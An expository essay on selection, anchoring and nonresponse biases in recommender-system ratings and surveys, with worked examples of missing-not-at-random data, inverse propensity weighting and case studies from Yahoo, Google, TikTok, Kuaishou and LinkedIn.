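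It can be hard to tell whether someone has formed a preference or discovered one. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) gave 16 people sliders for changing the style of a draft written by a language model. The software chose the sliders by finding how the model's drafts tended to vary. Participants found the sliders useful, but 15 of the 16 said they would not have thought to request the same changes in a typed prompt. The sliders may have created preferences for these changes, or helped people recognise preferences they already had but could not put into words.

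Premise 2 is therefore more likely to hold for some preferences than others. People usually know which of two familiar things they like better, and which things they love or can't stand. They are less likely to have a preference precise enough to determine whether a film deserves three stars or four. Many cells in Y, the table of true likings, might be better filled with a range than a single number.

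### Whether an answer can be biased without a true value

If some cells of Y have no exact value, a sceptic can argue that it makes no sense to speak of bias there:

1. An answer is biased if it deviates from a true value.
2. Some preferences have no value until someone asks about them.
3. Answers that express those preferences therefore cannot be biased.

Premise 2 of the sceptic's argument is probably true of some preferences, such as the exact price a student would pay for a keyboard. But a vague preference can still rule some answers out. The sceptic's conclusion that no answer can be wrong, however the question is phrased, therefore holds at most for answers that the preference leaves open. For example, there may be no fact about whether Ruth, the imaginary horror fan, thinks a drama is worth three stars or three and a half. If a display led her to give five stars to a romance she disliked,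 her answer would still be wrong.

Premise 1 is a bigger problem, because bias can be defined without reference to a true value. Adomavicius and colleagues define it as deviation from a norm, their condition of independence. Similarly, an essay may have no exactly correct mark, so that 62 and 66 are both defensible. But if an examiner gives 66 to essays in one typeface and 62 to the same essays in another, the marking is biased.

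Even without an exact Y to compare with the report, R, a researcher can compare reports made under different displays. Because a person's first answer can affect their second, the researcher shows each person one randomly chosen display and compares the average answers. If the displays differ only in something irrelevant, any systematic difference in the answers is bias.

The sceptic can reply that someone has to decide which influences are irrelevant. If people form preferences from whatever is in front of them, the context may be part of the preference. Watching a comedy with friends, for example, makes it funnier. This is a fair point, and whether an influence is irrelevant depends on what the service wants to know. A service deciding whether to recommend more dramas to Ruth has no use for an answer that depends on her social security number, and she would probably disown that answer.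 Other influences are harder to classify, such as reminding users how long they have been scrolling before asking whether they want more videos. For such cases, Slovic suggests that survey designers should act as architects, who help respondents build a defensible answer, rather than archaeologists, who try to uncover an existing one.

A difference between two sets of answers shows that the method matters, but the sceptic is right that it doesn't show which set to trust. With star ratings, a page without a predicted score is a natural baseline. The casino experiment had no such baseline, since a gambler has to either choose a bet or price it. Researchers call the long shot "overpriced", but Slovic points out that this means only that people price it higher than their choices imply, not that the choices are their true preferences.

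### A show labelled a perfect match

Suppose a service tells a randomly chosen half of its viewers that a new show is a perfect match for them. Those viewers give it an average of 4 stars, and the others give it 3.5. The label may have changed only the ratings, or it may have made viewers enjoy the show more.

Adomavicius and colleagues list mechanisms by which a label could change how much viewers enjoy a show or only how they rate it. Seeing the label beforehand may put viewers in a mood to like the show, so they enjoy it more. Or viewers who trust the service may treat the label as a clue to the right answer when they rate the show. Experiments with altered predictions have found that ratings shift even when people rate something immediately after watching it, so faulty memory can't be the whole explanation. The shift could still come from greater enjoyment or from a change in the rating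 alone.

Experiments with real money don't settle the question either. When researchers raised a song's predicted rating by one star, people were willing to pay almost 20% more for it, even after hearing a sample, so they probably weren't just answering carelessly. The students who listened to the unpleasant noise also had money at stake. An irrelevant number changed their prices by more than half, but it didn't change how they ranked the noise against other annoyances.

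Four tests would help to separate the two explanations:

| Test | If only the rating changed | If enjoyment rose |
|---|---|---|
| Show the label after the viewing, just before the rating | Ratings still rise to about 4 | Ratings stay at about 3.5 |
| Ask viewers to rank the show against others they watched without labels | Its rank stays the same | Its rank rises |
| Record laughter and attention during the show | Both groups react alike | The labelled group reacts more |
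| Reveal that the label was random and ask for a new rating | Ratings fall back towards 3.5 | Ratings stay closer to 4 |

None of these tests is decisive alone. The label could influence a ranking as well as a rating, and viewers who learn that the label was random might rate the show lower out of annoyance. If all four tests supported the same explanation, though, the other would be hard to defend. The extra half-star could also come partly from enjoyment and partly from the rating process.

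Existing evidence slightly favours the view that only people's ratings change, not their enjoyment. Adomavicius and colleagues report that lists of top recommendations bias later ratings when they display predicted scores, but have no discernible effect when they don't. If people enjoyed things more because a system had picked them out, the lists without scores should have had some effect too. But calling something a "perfect match" is a stronger claim than putting it on a list, and may raise expectations more. Researchers also know little about whether the effect lasts. A follow-up a month later, with no label on the screen, would help answer that.

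Even if the extra enjoyment is real and every viewer reports it accurately, the ratings can lead the service to rank shows in the wrong order. Suppose a second, unlabelled show averages 3.8 stars. A system that trains on the raw ratings will rank the first show, with its 4 stars, above the second. Without the label the first would have averaged only 3.5, and with the same label the second might have averaged 4.3.

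## Which items users choose to rate

Premise 3 of the argument for asking users is that the answers a service collects represent its users and its items. Items are easier to study than users, because researchers can compare the ratings people volunteer with ratings of items drawn at random. To isolate the effect of selection, we can assume for now that every rating is accurate, so the report, R, always equals the true liking, Y. A service can still be badly wrong about what people like if they rate some kinds of item more than others. Its recommendations also affect which items get ratings, but users' own choices would skew the ratings even if it recommended everything equally often.

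### Three kinds of missing data

Whether missing ratings do harm depends on why they are missing. The statisticians Roderick Little and Donald Rubin distinguished three cases, which also apply to the tables of true likings, Y, and observed answers, O.

- Ratings are missing completely at random if the chance that a rating is absent has nothing to do with anyone's likings. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering*, give the example of a coin flip that decides whether each item a user looks at receives a rating. In symbols, P(O | Y) = P(O).
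- Ratings are missing at random if that chance depends only on ratings the service already has. A film service might ask about a sequel mainly when a viewer gave the original five stars. In symbols, P(O | Y) = P(O | observed part of Y).
- Ratings are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing ratings themselves. Viewers who disliked the sequel might not bother to rate it.

The name "missing at random" is confusing, because the missing ratings can follow a strong pattern. Suppose 50 viewers gave the original film five stars, another 50 gave it one, and each viewer would give the sequel the same rating as the original. The service gets ratings of the sequel from 45 of the fans and 5 of the others. Those ratings average 4.6 stars, although the true average is 3. But the service knows how everyone rated the original, so it can average each group separately, give the two groups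 equal weight and get 3.

That repair fails when viewers decide whether to answer. If some fans of the original found the sequel disappointing and said nothing, the fans' ratings will overstate how much even fans liked it. The service cannot tell from its records by how much.

The same difference affects more complicated models. The probability of the observed data has one part for the ratings and a second for which ratings are present. When ratings are missing at random, the second part does not depend on the model of people's tastes, so engineers can leave it out and fit the model to the observed ratings alone. Otherwise, the two parts don't separate, and leaving out the second biases the model. Marlin and Zemel wrote in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (2009) that nearly all research on recommender systems assumed that ratings were missing at random.

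### Songs drawn at random

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) tested that assumption on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the service played next. In August and September 2006, 35,786 users joined the study through a link in the player. Most of the analysis covers the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the study's songs.

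The researchers drew 1,000 songs at random from those with at least 500 ratings. They showed each user ten of these songs, also chosen at random, with the title, the artist and a 30-second clip, and asked them to rate each one. For comparison, they looked up the ratings the same users had given to any of the 1,000 songs while listening normally.

The published charts show the two distributions without percentages, but these can be estimated from other figures. Schnabel and colleagues reused the distribution for random songs in a simulation, and Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely users were to have rated a song, depending on how much they liked it. Multiplying the distribution by these probabilities gives approximate percentages for the songs users chose to rate.

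| Stars | Share of ratings, random songs | Share of ratings, songs users chose | Estimated chance that a user had rated such a song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 31% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 24% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 14% | 16% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 6% | 17% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3% | 25% | 22.5% |

Users gave four or five stars to about 42% of the songs they chose to rate, but to only about 9% of the random songs. The average rating was about 2.9 stars for chosen songs and 1.8 for random ones. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) describes the same distributions, with ratings of chosen songs clustering at one and five stars and ratings of random songs becoming steadily rarer from one star to five.

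The study probably didn't make people harsher in general, even though they were judging clips on a survey page. In about 1,700 cases a user had rated the same song both in the study and in normal use, and the two ratings agreed well. A smaller effect is still possible, because users probably knew the songs they had already rated. Someone who hears 30 seconds of an unfamiliar song may judge it more severely than they would after several plays.

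Marlin and colleagues also point out that different distributions don't prove that ratings are missing not at random. LaunchCast played people more of what they had rated highly, so a jazz fan would hear more jazz and give more high ratings, even if they rated every song they heard. If the recorded ratings alone determined what the service played, the missing ratings would still count as missing at random.

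For this reason the researchers also asked users about their habits, and 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. When asked how often they rate songs they hear, 94% chose "very often" for songs they love, 73% for songs they like, 37% for songs they feel neutral about, 64% for songs they don't like and 78% for songs they hate. Together with the rating distributions, these answers are strong evidence that LaunchCast ratings are not missing at random.

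These answers don't quite match the estimates in the table. Users said they rate hated songs more readily than neutral ones, yet they had rated a smaller share of the one-star songs than of the three-star songs. This is probably because the survey covered songs a user hears, while the estimates cover all 1,000 songs, including many the user never heard. Users have to come across a song before they can decide whether to rate it, and they probably heard few songs they hated because they could steer the service away from them.

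### Reasons to rate

*Recommender Systems: Missing Data and Statistical Model Estimation* (2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, calls the lack of ratings for neutral songs an "apathy effect". LaunchCast listeners could control what came next only by rating songs, so they had a reason to rate songs they loved or hated, but little reason to rate songs they didn't mind. The researchers expect some bias of this kind wherever users choose what to rate, but they think its form will depend on what users gain by rating.

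When YouTube used star ratings, about 90% of them were the maximum five. *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders* (2021) reports 61% dislikes and 39% likes on Piki, a music app that chooses the songs, even though Piki had tailored two-thirds of them to the listener and picked the rest at random. The two services differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that people volunteer praise more readily than their average opinion would suggest.

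Researchers make different assumptions about which films people rate. Saito (2019), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, writes that people usually watch and rate films they like and rarely rate films they don't. A simulation in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026) instead assumes that people rate films they feel strongly about in either direction. The average rating will be too high if viewers rate only what they like, but if they skip only the films they feel neutral about, it could be roughly right while the ratings make opinion look far more divided than it is.

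### One listener and a hundred songs

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a listener loves 10 of 100 songs and would give them five stars each, feels neutral about 30 and would give them three, and dislikes the other 60 and would give them one. Their true average rating is (50 + 90 + 60)/100, or 2.0 stars.

The listener rates a song they love with probability 0.5, a neutral song with probability 0.1 and a disliked song with probability 0.02. On average, the service receives 5 ratings of loved songs, 3 of neutral songs and 1.2 of disliked songs. These 9.2 ratings total 25 + 9 + 1.2 = 35.2 stars, an average of about 3.8. Although every rating is accurate, the listener appears to enjoy most of a catalogue that they mostly dislike.

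As with systematic errors in behaviour, more data of the same kind would not help.

### Inverse propensity weighting

If the service knew how likely the listener was to rate each song, called the song's propensity, it could correct the distortion. A disliked song has a propensity of 0.02, so for every disliked song the listener rates, there are on average 50 disliked songs in the catalogue. The service can therefore count that rating 50 times. This method, inverse propensity weighting, weights each observed rating by one divided by its propensity. Schnabel and colleagues brought it to recommender systems from survey sampling and the study of cause and effect.

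For a table with N cells, where each cell has a true liking Y, an indicator O and a propensity P, the estimate of the average liking is:

Estimate = (1/N) × Σ (O × Y / P)

Cells without a rating have an O of zero and drop out, so the service can calculate the sum from the ratings it has. O equals one with probability P and zero otherwise, which means that its expected value is P. It takes two lines to show that the estimate is unbiased:

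Expected estimate = (1/N) × Σ (P × Y / P)

= (1/N) × Σ Y, the true average

The proof requires every propensity to be above zero and correctly known. It doesn't require any assumption about what people like. Applied to the listener with 100 songs, the method gives:

| Songs | Stars | Propensity | Expected ratings | Weight | Weighted ratings | Weighted stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 loved | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
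| 30 neutral | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 60 disliked | 1 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | | | 9.2 | | 100 | 200 |

Dividing 200 weighted stars by 100 songs gives the true average of 2.0. The estimate is right on average across listeners like this one, but not for each of them. About 30% of these listeners would rate none of the songs they dislike, and their estimates would usually be too low. Others would happen to rate two or three, and their estimates would usually be too high.

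A real service has to estimate the propensities. If they depend only on how much the user likes an item, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a user rates an item worth *r* stars:

Propensity = (share of observed ratings with *r* stars × overall chance of a rating) / (share of all items worth *r* stars)

The service can count both quantities in the numerator from its own records. For the denominator, it needs a sample of ratings for items drawn at random, though a small one may be enough. Marlin and colleagues estimated the probabilities for LaunchCast using just 400 people's ratings of random songs.

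With the same weights, replacing Y in the formula with the error of a prediction gives an unbiased estimate of a model's average error over the whole table. Engineers can then train a model to minimise that estimate. Schnabel and colleagues did this with matrix factorisation, training on the songs Yahoo's users chose to rate and testing on songs chosen at random. Weighting reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.38 to 0.99 stars.

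Much of this gain probably came from predicting the average rating more accurately. By the approximate shares above, guessing 1.8 stars for every random song would give an error of about 1.1 stars, which beats the unweighted model. Lowering every prediction equally doesn't change which songs a service puts first, but Marlin and Zemel found that models which account for missing ratings also rank random songs better.

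Schnabel and colleagues also ran their own experiment, asking 290 online workers to find the coat they most wanted in a simulated shop with 300 coats. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. Weighting reduced the error only slightly, from 1.10 to 1.05 stars. The selection may have been milder, since workers chose which coats to look at but could not rate only their favourites.

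### Why the usual test hides the problem

Engineers usually test a model by hiding some of the recorded ratings, training it on the rest and checking how well it predicts the hidden ones. If users chose which items to rate, both sets of ratings have the same skew. A model that predicts ratings too high for the catalogue as a whole will then look accurate, because the hidden ratings are too high as well. Marlin and Zemel describe this as two biases that cancel out.

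The 2011 follow-up to the Yahoo study illustrates this with an extreme case. Suppose users submit only five-star ratings. A model will learn to predict five stars for everything, and its error on the hidden ratings will be zero. But if all the unrated items deserve one star, its predictions for them will be as wrong as possible.

The problem also appeared in real data. Marlin and Zemel tested a model that groups listeners with similar tastes against two extended versions that also represented how likely people are to rate songs they like or dislike. The basic model predicted ratings significantly better on songs that users had chosen to rate, but the extended models did better on random songs, so an engineer who ran only the usual test on user-chosen songs would have picked the wrong model.

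The difference can be large. In the original study, Marlin and colleagues found an average error of 1.21 stars on random songs for the basic model and 0.71 for an extended model that used the rating probabilities from the 400 people mentioned above. When the extended model had to learn those probabilities itself, it still beat the basic model, but its error was far above 0.71 even with strong hints about the right values, because volunteered ratings contain little information about how users chose what to rate.

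Schnabel and colleagues explain the effect with horror and romance films, adapting an example by Harald Steck. Horror lovers give every horror film five stars and every romance film one, romance lovers do the opposite, and everyone gives dramas three. Both groups mostly rate films they like, so there are few one-star ratings, and mistakes about disliked films are rarely detected.

Suppose the two groups are the same size, each genre has the same number of films, and people are as likely as the listener above to rate items they love, feel neutral about or dislike. A "taste-blind" model predicts five stars for every horror film and romance and three for every drama. A "cautious" model correctly identifies the genre each person prefers, but predicts four stars for that genre, three for dramas and two for the genre they dislike.

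| Model | True average error | Average error on observed ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste-blind | 1.33 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| Cautious | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The taste-blind model scores much better on the usual test, even though it would recommend romances to horror lovers as readily as horror films. The cautious model would rank every viewer's films correctly.

Schnabel and colleagues obtained a similar reversal in a more realistic simulation. They took 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and used matrix factorisation to fill in the missing ratings. They adjusted the completed table to match the rating distribution for Yahoo's random songs, then hid about 95% of it. Each star below four made a rating four times less likely to remain visible. One-star ratings made up about half of the full table but only 6% of the visible part.

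The researchers then made two tables of predictions by copying the true ratings and adding mistakes. In one table, they changed one-star ratings to five stars until half of the predicted fives were wrong. In the other, they did the same with four-star ratings. Predicting five stars for a film someone hates is worse than doing so for a film they like, and the true average error was 0.102 stars in the first table and 0.026 in the second.

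Averaging over the visible ratings made the worse predictions look more accurate, with an estimated error of 0.011 for the table with altered 1s and 0.173 for the table with altered 4s. Inverse propensity weighting gave 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors. The researchers had set the propensities, so this result shows how weighting performs when the propensities are known exactly.

### High ratings and popular items

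*The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of books on Goodreads, films on MovieLens, businesses on Google Maps and restaurants on Yelp. High ratings were more common than low ones on all four services, and they were especially concentrated on popular items. In the MovieLens data, about 20% of the films received about 65% of the ratings. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) found that bias corrections worked better when they allowed the chance of a rating to depend on both the item and the number of stars, though estimating so many probabilities requires much more data.

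To see how this pattern affects recommendations, Mansoury and colleagues changed the top ratings of the most popular items to the lowest rating and retrained a model. The model spread its recommendations over more items, but its measured accuracy fell. The researchers point out that this may not mean the recommendations were worse, because the hidden test ratings also favoured popular items.

They then tried a gentler change, replacing each rating with its rank among all the ratings the same item had received. A four-star rating then counts for less if most people gave the item five. This usually spread recommendations more evenly with little loss of measured accuracy, and sometimes accuracy rose. In one of the less favourable cases, a method that relies on similar users spread its MovieLens recommendations 76% more evenly but lost 7.6% of its measured accuracy.

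High ratings for popular items are weaker evidence of selection than the Yahoo results. A film can become popular because it is good, in which case its high ratings are deserved. To separate quality from selection, researchers would need ratings from people who would not have chosen the film, and these four datasets don't include a random sample of such ratings. Ranking ratings within each item could therefore remove some real differences in quality along with the bias.

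Other researchers treat missing ratings as information. *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026) jointly models the ratings and which films each person has rated, and this improved predictions on the MovieLens data. The improvement makes sense, because rating twenty horror films and no romances reveals something about a person's taste. But the test again used hidden ratings from the same dataset, and *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) warns that such MovieLens tests cover only films that people had already rated.

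Ratings of random items remain scarce. *BPL* (2025) and *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) test their methods on the random songs that LaunchCast listeners rated in 2006, and the second also uses the coat ratings. The LaunchCast data avoid the bias that arises when listeners choose which songs to rate, but they cover only listeners who clicked the link to join the study.

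## Who answers and who stays silent

Even when a service picks songs at random, as in the LaunchCast study, it gets ratings only from people who agree to take part. Nobody knows how the other listeners would have rated the same songs, and those ratings may be related to their reasons for not taking part. Premise 3, that the answers represent a service's users as well as its items, can therefore fail even if the items are chosen perfectly.

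Nonresponse bias is the selection bias that arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who ignore it. The same person may also answer on one occasion and not on another. A viewer may answer a survey after a good film but close the app in annoyance after a bad one.

### Nonresponse bias at a 2% response rate

For an average, the size of the bias depends on two things: the share of people who don't respond, and how far their average differs from that of the people who do. If *r* is the response rate, the true average is *r* × (respondents' average) + (1 − *r*) × (nonrespondents' average). Subtracting this from the respondents' average gives:

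Nonresponse bias = (1 − *r*) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019), which describes surveys at LinkedIn, uses the same formula with the sign reversed.

Suppose 2% of users answer a survey and give an average of 4.5 stars, while the other 98% would have given an average of 4. The survey result is then too high by 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.49 stars, which is nearly the whole difference between the two groups. Collecting more answers at the same response rate wouldn't reduce this bias. A service that sent a million invitations would get 20,000 answers, and if ratings typically varied by about a star, the usual margin of error would be less than 0.02 stars, even though the estimate was off by almost half a star.

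Raising the response rate may not reduce the bias, because the difference between users who answer and users who don't can grow along with it. Suppose 600,000 of a million users are satisfied. If 2.5% of satisfied users and 1.25% of dissatisfied users answer a survey, the service gets 15,000 answers from satisfied users and 5,000 from dissatisfied ones. The result is 75% satisfied, which is 15 percentage points too high. If reminders raise the two rates to 50% and 25%, the overall response rate rises from 2% to 40%, but the result is still 75% because satisfied users are still twice as likely to answer.

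A very high response rate limits the error, since if 98% of users answered, the result could be off by at most two percentage points. But online services can't realistically achieve rates close to that. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) describes a research platform whose developers were investigating whether they needed incentives to get active readers to answer surveys. Incentives would reduce the bias only if they mainly attracted people whose opinions were missing.

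### Google's satisfaction surveys

The most detailed evidence from a recommender system comes from *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse et al., 2020), which uses a large commercial service at Google as a case study. The service showed surveys uniformly to all users and asked each to rate an item sampled from their recent history. Users answered about 2% of the surveys.

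The researchers found that surveys with higher satisfaction scores had higher response rates. They don't explain how they scored surveys that nobody answered, so the strength of the relationship is hard to judge. But most of the answers they collected were favourable, which they attribute partly to people choosing when to respond.

The service trained a model on the answers to predict how satisfied each user would be with each item, and it used those predictions when ranking items for everyone. People who rarely answered surveys therefore got recommendations based partly on a model trained mostly on answers from people who often did.

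To correct this, Christakopoulou and colleagues built a neural network that predicts both the satisfaction score and the chance that the user will answer the survey. Both predictions use the same information about the user, the item and the context, such as favourite topics, the item's popularity and the time of day. The network learns to predict satisfaction only from answered surveys, but it learns to predict responses from every survey shown. During training, it weights each satisfaction answer by the inverse of the predicted chance of an answer, a method called inverse propensity weighting.

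Because 98% of surveys went unanswered, the response output learned slowly. The researchers therefore trained it on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then rescaled its predictions to match the real response rate. Very small predicted chances of a response produce huge weights, which make the results erratic, so the researchers clipped the weights, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rate as limits.

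If those percentiles were 1% and 2.5%, the weights would range from 40 to 100. An answer from someone with a 0.2% chance of responding should count 500 times, but it would count only 100 times, the same as an answer from someone with a 1% chance. Clipping makes the model more stable, but it corrects least for the people who are least likely to respond.

In tests on past data, the new model made smaller errors than the old one for people who were unlikely to respond, and did no worse for the rest. Christakopoulou and colleagues then compared the two in a live test, with users sorted into six groups by response rate. Unsatisfying experiences became less common overall. The improvement was largest in the group with the lowest response rate, below 0.84%, while the new model did slightly worse in the highest group, where users answered between 2.6% and 4.8% of surveys. One would expect this pattern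 if the old model had been serving frequent respondents at the expense of everyone else.

In the tests on past data, though, the researchers could measure errors only on answered surveys. The tests show that the model improved for reluctant people on the rare occasions when they responded, but those people's opinions on all other occasions are still unknown.

### Surveys on TikTok and Kuaishou

In *USM*, short for "Unbiased Survey Modeling", Yu, Li and colleagues at TikTok (December 2024) describe a similar correction for surveys in the app's video feed. They use one survey that asks whether people liked a video and another that asks whether it is suitable for the platform. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" to the second can then give a reason, such as sexual or violent content.

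The team trained a separate model to predict who would submit an answer. One of its most useful inputs was the number of surveys a person had submitted before. The main model then gave more weight to answers from people who seldom submit them.

Yu and colleagues looked at the quarter of cases in which an answer was least likely. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen disliked video as more likely to be disliked than a randomly chosen other video. Accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.855 in that quarter, compared with 0.742 to 0.766 overall.

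The corrected model's predicted rates were still inaccurate. In the reluctant quarter, the uncorrected model predicted 74% too few complaints about sexual content, and the corrected model still predicted 46% too few. For inappropriate content in general, the error went from 57% too many complaints to 30% too few. These figures probably rest on few answers, since they concern the people who answer least. They suggest that weighting helped the model distinguish good videos from bad ones but did not make its predicted complaint rates reliable.

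In live tests, the share of survey answers reporting sexual content fell by 1.44%, and the share reporting inappropriate content fell by 3.53%. When the team also weighted the outcome by each person's chance of answering, the drop in reports of sexual content was 3.9%. The larger figure fits the idea that users who are less likely to answer gained most, but it depends on the same predictions of who answers that the team used in training. After the launch, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These are better evidence because people can report or dislike a video without getting a survey, but they still come only from users who choose to give this feedback.

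Not all later systems have adopted this correction. Meta weights its Reels survey for nonresponse, but the Kuaishou system that Li described in January 2026 includes no such weights in its training objective. Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and people click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, so it gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

Kuaishou also shows the question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. This rule sensibly tries to ensure that people have seen enough to judge. But someone who swipes away after three seconds, perhaps because the video is awful, is never asked, so the survey measures satisfaction only among people who chose to keep watching.

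In a seven-day live test of Kuaishou's system in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. In offline tests, it also beat an earlier method designed to handle selection bias, but those tests covered only videos that respondents had rated, so they provide no evidence about silent users.

Kuaishou has since deployed a method that avoids the problem in training but not in evaluation. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) train the ranking on behaviour, without needing questionnaire answers. Their model gives more weight to videos whose behavioural signals conflict, for instance when it predicts a long viewing time but few likes. Shao and colleagues then use questionnaires to check whether the resulting ranking satisfies people better. That check could still be misleading if silent users feel differently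 from respondents.

### Conversations with customers who left no rating

Services can rarely find out what silent users thought. Customer-service departments are a partial exception, because they keep transcripts of conversations with people who ignored the follow-up survey.

Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had a language model, GPT-4.1, read 8,880 customer-service sessions at a consumer-goods company and estimate each customer's satisfaction from one to five. Only 537 of the sessions, about 6%, came with a rating from the customer. The model's estimates averaged 3.62 for those sessions and 2.91 for the rest. Putting these figures into the formula gives a bias of 0.94 × 0.71, or 0.67 points, and an average of about 2.95 for all the sessions. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 2.91 as the average for the whole set.)

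Both averages in this comparison come from the same model, which is an advantage. But the model's estimates are imperfect, with a correlation of about 0.65 with the ratings customers gave in the chat, and Hong and Potteiger could check them only for customers who gave ratings. They therefore caution that the size of the gap is uncertain. Their reading of the transcripts suggests one way the gap could be overstated. When the model's estimate was far below the customer's rating, the model had usually given the session a low score because the problem remained unsolved, while the customer was happy with how the agent had handled it. If unrated sessions more often ended with the problem unsolved, the model may have underrated them.

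An older study of Samsung's live chat, *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018), found a gap in the same direction. Customers rated 16.2% of the 166,843 chats it analysed. Among customers who gave a rating, 79.7% were neutral or positive. A model trained on the rated chats estimated that only 45.5% of customers who gave no rating were neutral or positive. Three people who read 100 of the unrated chats agreed only moderately with the model's classifications, so the exact estimate is not very reliable. But only a very large error would eliminate a gap of 34 percentage points.

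Neither study is about a recommender system. People who contact customer service usually have a problem, so dissatisfaction is likely to be more common among them than among people watching videos. The studies make it plausible that a lot of dissatisfaction can go unreported, but a video service can't assume that its own rates would be the same.

### Who buys and who bothers to write

Product reviews come from people who choose to write them, not from an invited random sample. On Amazon and similar sites, ratings often form a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star reviews, a smaller cluster at one star and few in between. In *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009) traced this shape to people's decisions about what to buy and whether to review it. People mostly buy things they expect to like, and buyers with strong opinions are more likely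 to write a review than buyers with moderate ones.

In an experiment, the researchers had every participant review the same music CD. These ratings had a single peak, while the CD's Amazon ratings were J-shaped and had a significantly higher average. This is good evidence that the J shape comes from who chooses to review a product, not just from what people think of it.

To see how the decisions to buy and to review combine, suppose 1,000 people would rate a product as in the second column of the table below. Those who would like it are more likely to buy it. Buyers then write a review with probability 0.5 if they would give one or five stars, 0.1 for two or four, and 0.05 for three.

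| Stars | Everyone | Buyers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| 3 | 400 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 200 | 120 | 12 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

In this example, buyers who would give one star are as likely to write a review as those who would give five. If everyone had received the product for free, reviews would have piled up equally at both ends, and the average would still have been 3. But most people who would have disliked the product never bought it, so when buyers with strong opinions review more often, high ratings are overrepresented.

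The right average depends on what a service wants to predict. The 3.5 predicts the next buyer's satisfaction fairly well, if future buyers resemble past ones. A recommender that suggests the product to people who would not have chosen it needs something closer to the 3.0. The 3.9 is wrong for both purposes. The decision to respond can probably produce a J-shaped distribution even when the decision to buy plays no part. Samsung's chat ratings formed a J, with 45% of raters very satisfied and 14% very dissatisfied, although everyone who used the chat presumably owned a Samsung product already and customers could not see each other's ratings.

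Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, found the same tendency on a much larger scale. In more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, ratings on most platforms clustered at the extremes. The clustering varied with how selective customers were about which products they reviewed. Experiments and surveys also supported the explanation that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write reviews. The researchers conclude that this selection makes reviews less informative. Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive and often do not reflect* reports their advice that shoppers pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the ratings.

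### Why the bias can go either way

The direction and size of the bias depend on what people gain by answering. A service therefore can't correct its survey results by subtracting a constant, which would work if respondents were always happier than everyone else by the same amount.

At LinkedIn, Duan and colleagues studied a survey that asked members how likely they were to recommend the product, on a scale from 0 to 10. The survey's score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. In the United States, members who were actively looking for jobs responded 0.96% of the time, six times as often as other members, and their score was 22.1 points higher. Job seekers probably had more reason to care how well LinkedIn worked.

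The overall response rate was about 0.6%. If the rate was the same in the United States, active job seekers made up 55% of the people surveyed there but 88% of those who answered, which would raise the score by about 7 points. When Duan and colleagues weighted the answers to match the membership by job-seeking status and activity level, the American score fell by a similar 6.5 points. The German score fell by 10.9 points and the Indian score by only 0.6, so a single correction for all three countries would have been badly wrong for at least one.

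Other circumstances can reverse the bias. Duan and colleagues warn that after a redesign, people who dislike the change become more likely to respond, perhaps because they hope to get the old version back. In TikTok's data, the people least likely to answer complained about sexual content far more than the uncorrected model predicted. Dissatisfied customers have a reason to answer a survey if they think complaining will help, but those who have given up may leave instead, as some of Samsung's customers may have done.

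A bias that varies between videos can also change how they rank. Suppose one video satisfies 60% of its viewers and another satisfies 70%. If satisfied viewers of the first are twice as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones, its survey score will be 75%. If all viewers of the second are equally likely to respond, its score will be 70%, and the service will rank the less satisfying video higher.

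### Inviting people at random

Defenders of surveys can reply that a service controls whom it asks, so it can avoid selection bias by inviting people at random. Random invitations do prevent enthusiasts from volunteering as often as they like. But an answer reaches the service only if the service asks and the person responds:

Chance of an answer = chance of an invitation × chance of responding if invited

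Random invitations give every user the same chance of being asked, but they don't change how likely each user is to answer. In the earlier example, the service could have chosen its million recipients at random and still found 75% satisfaction instead of 60%. The Google surveys went to all users uniformly, yet more satisfied users still responded at a higher rate.

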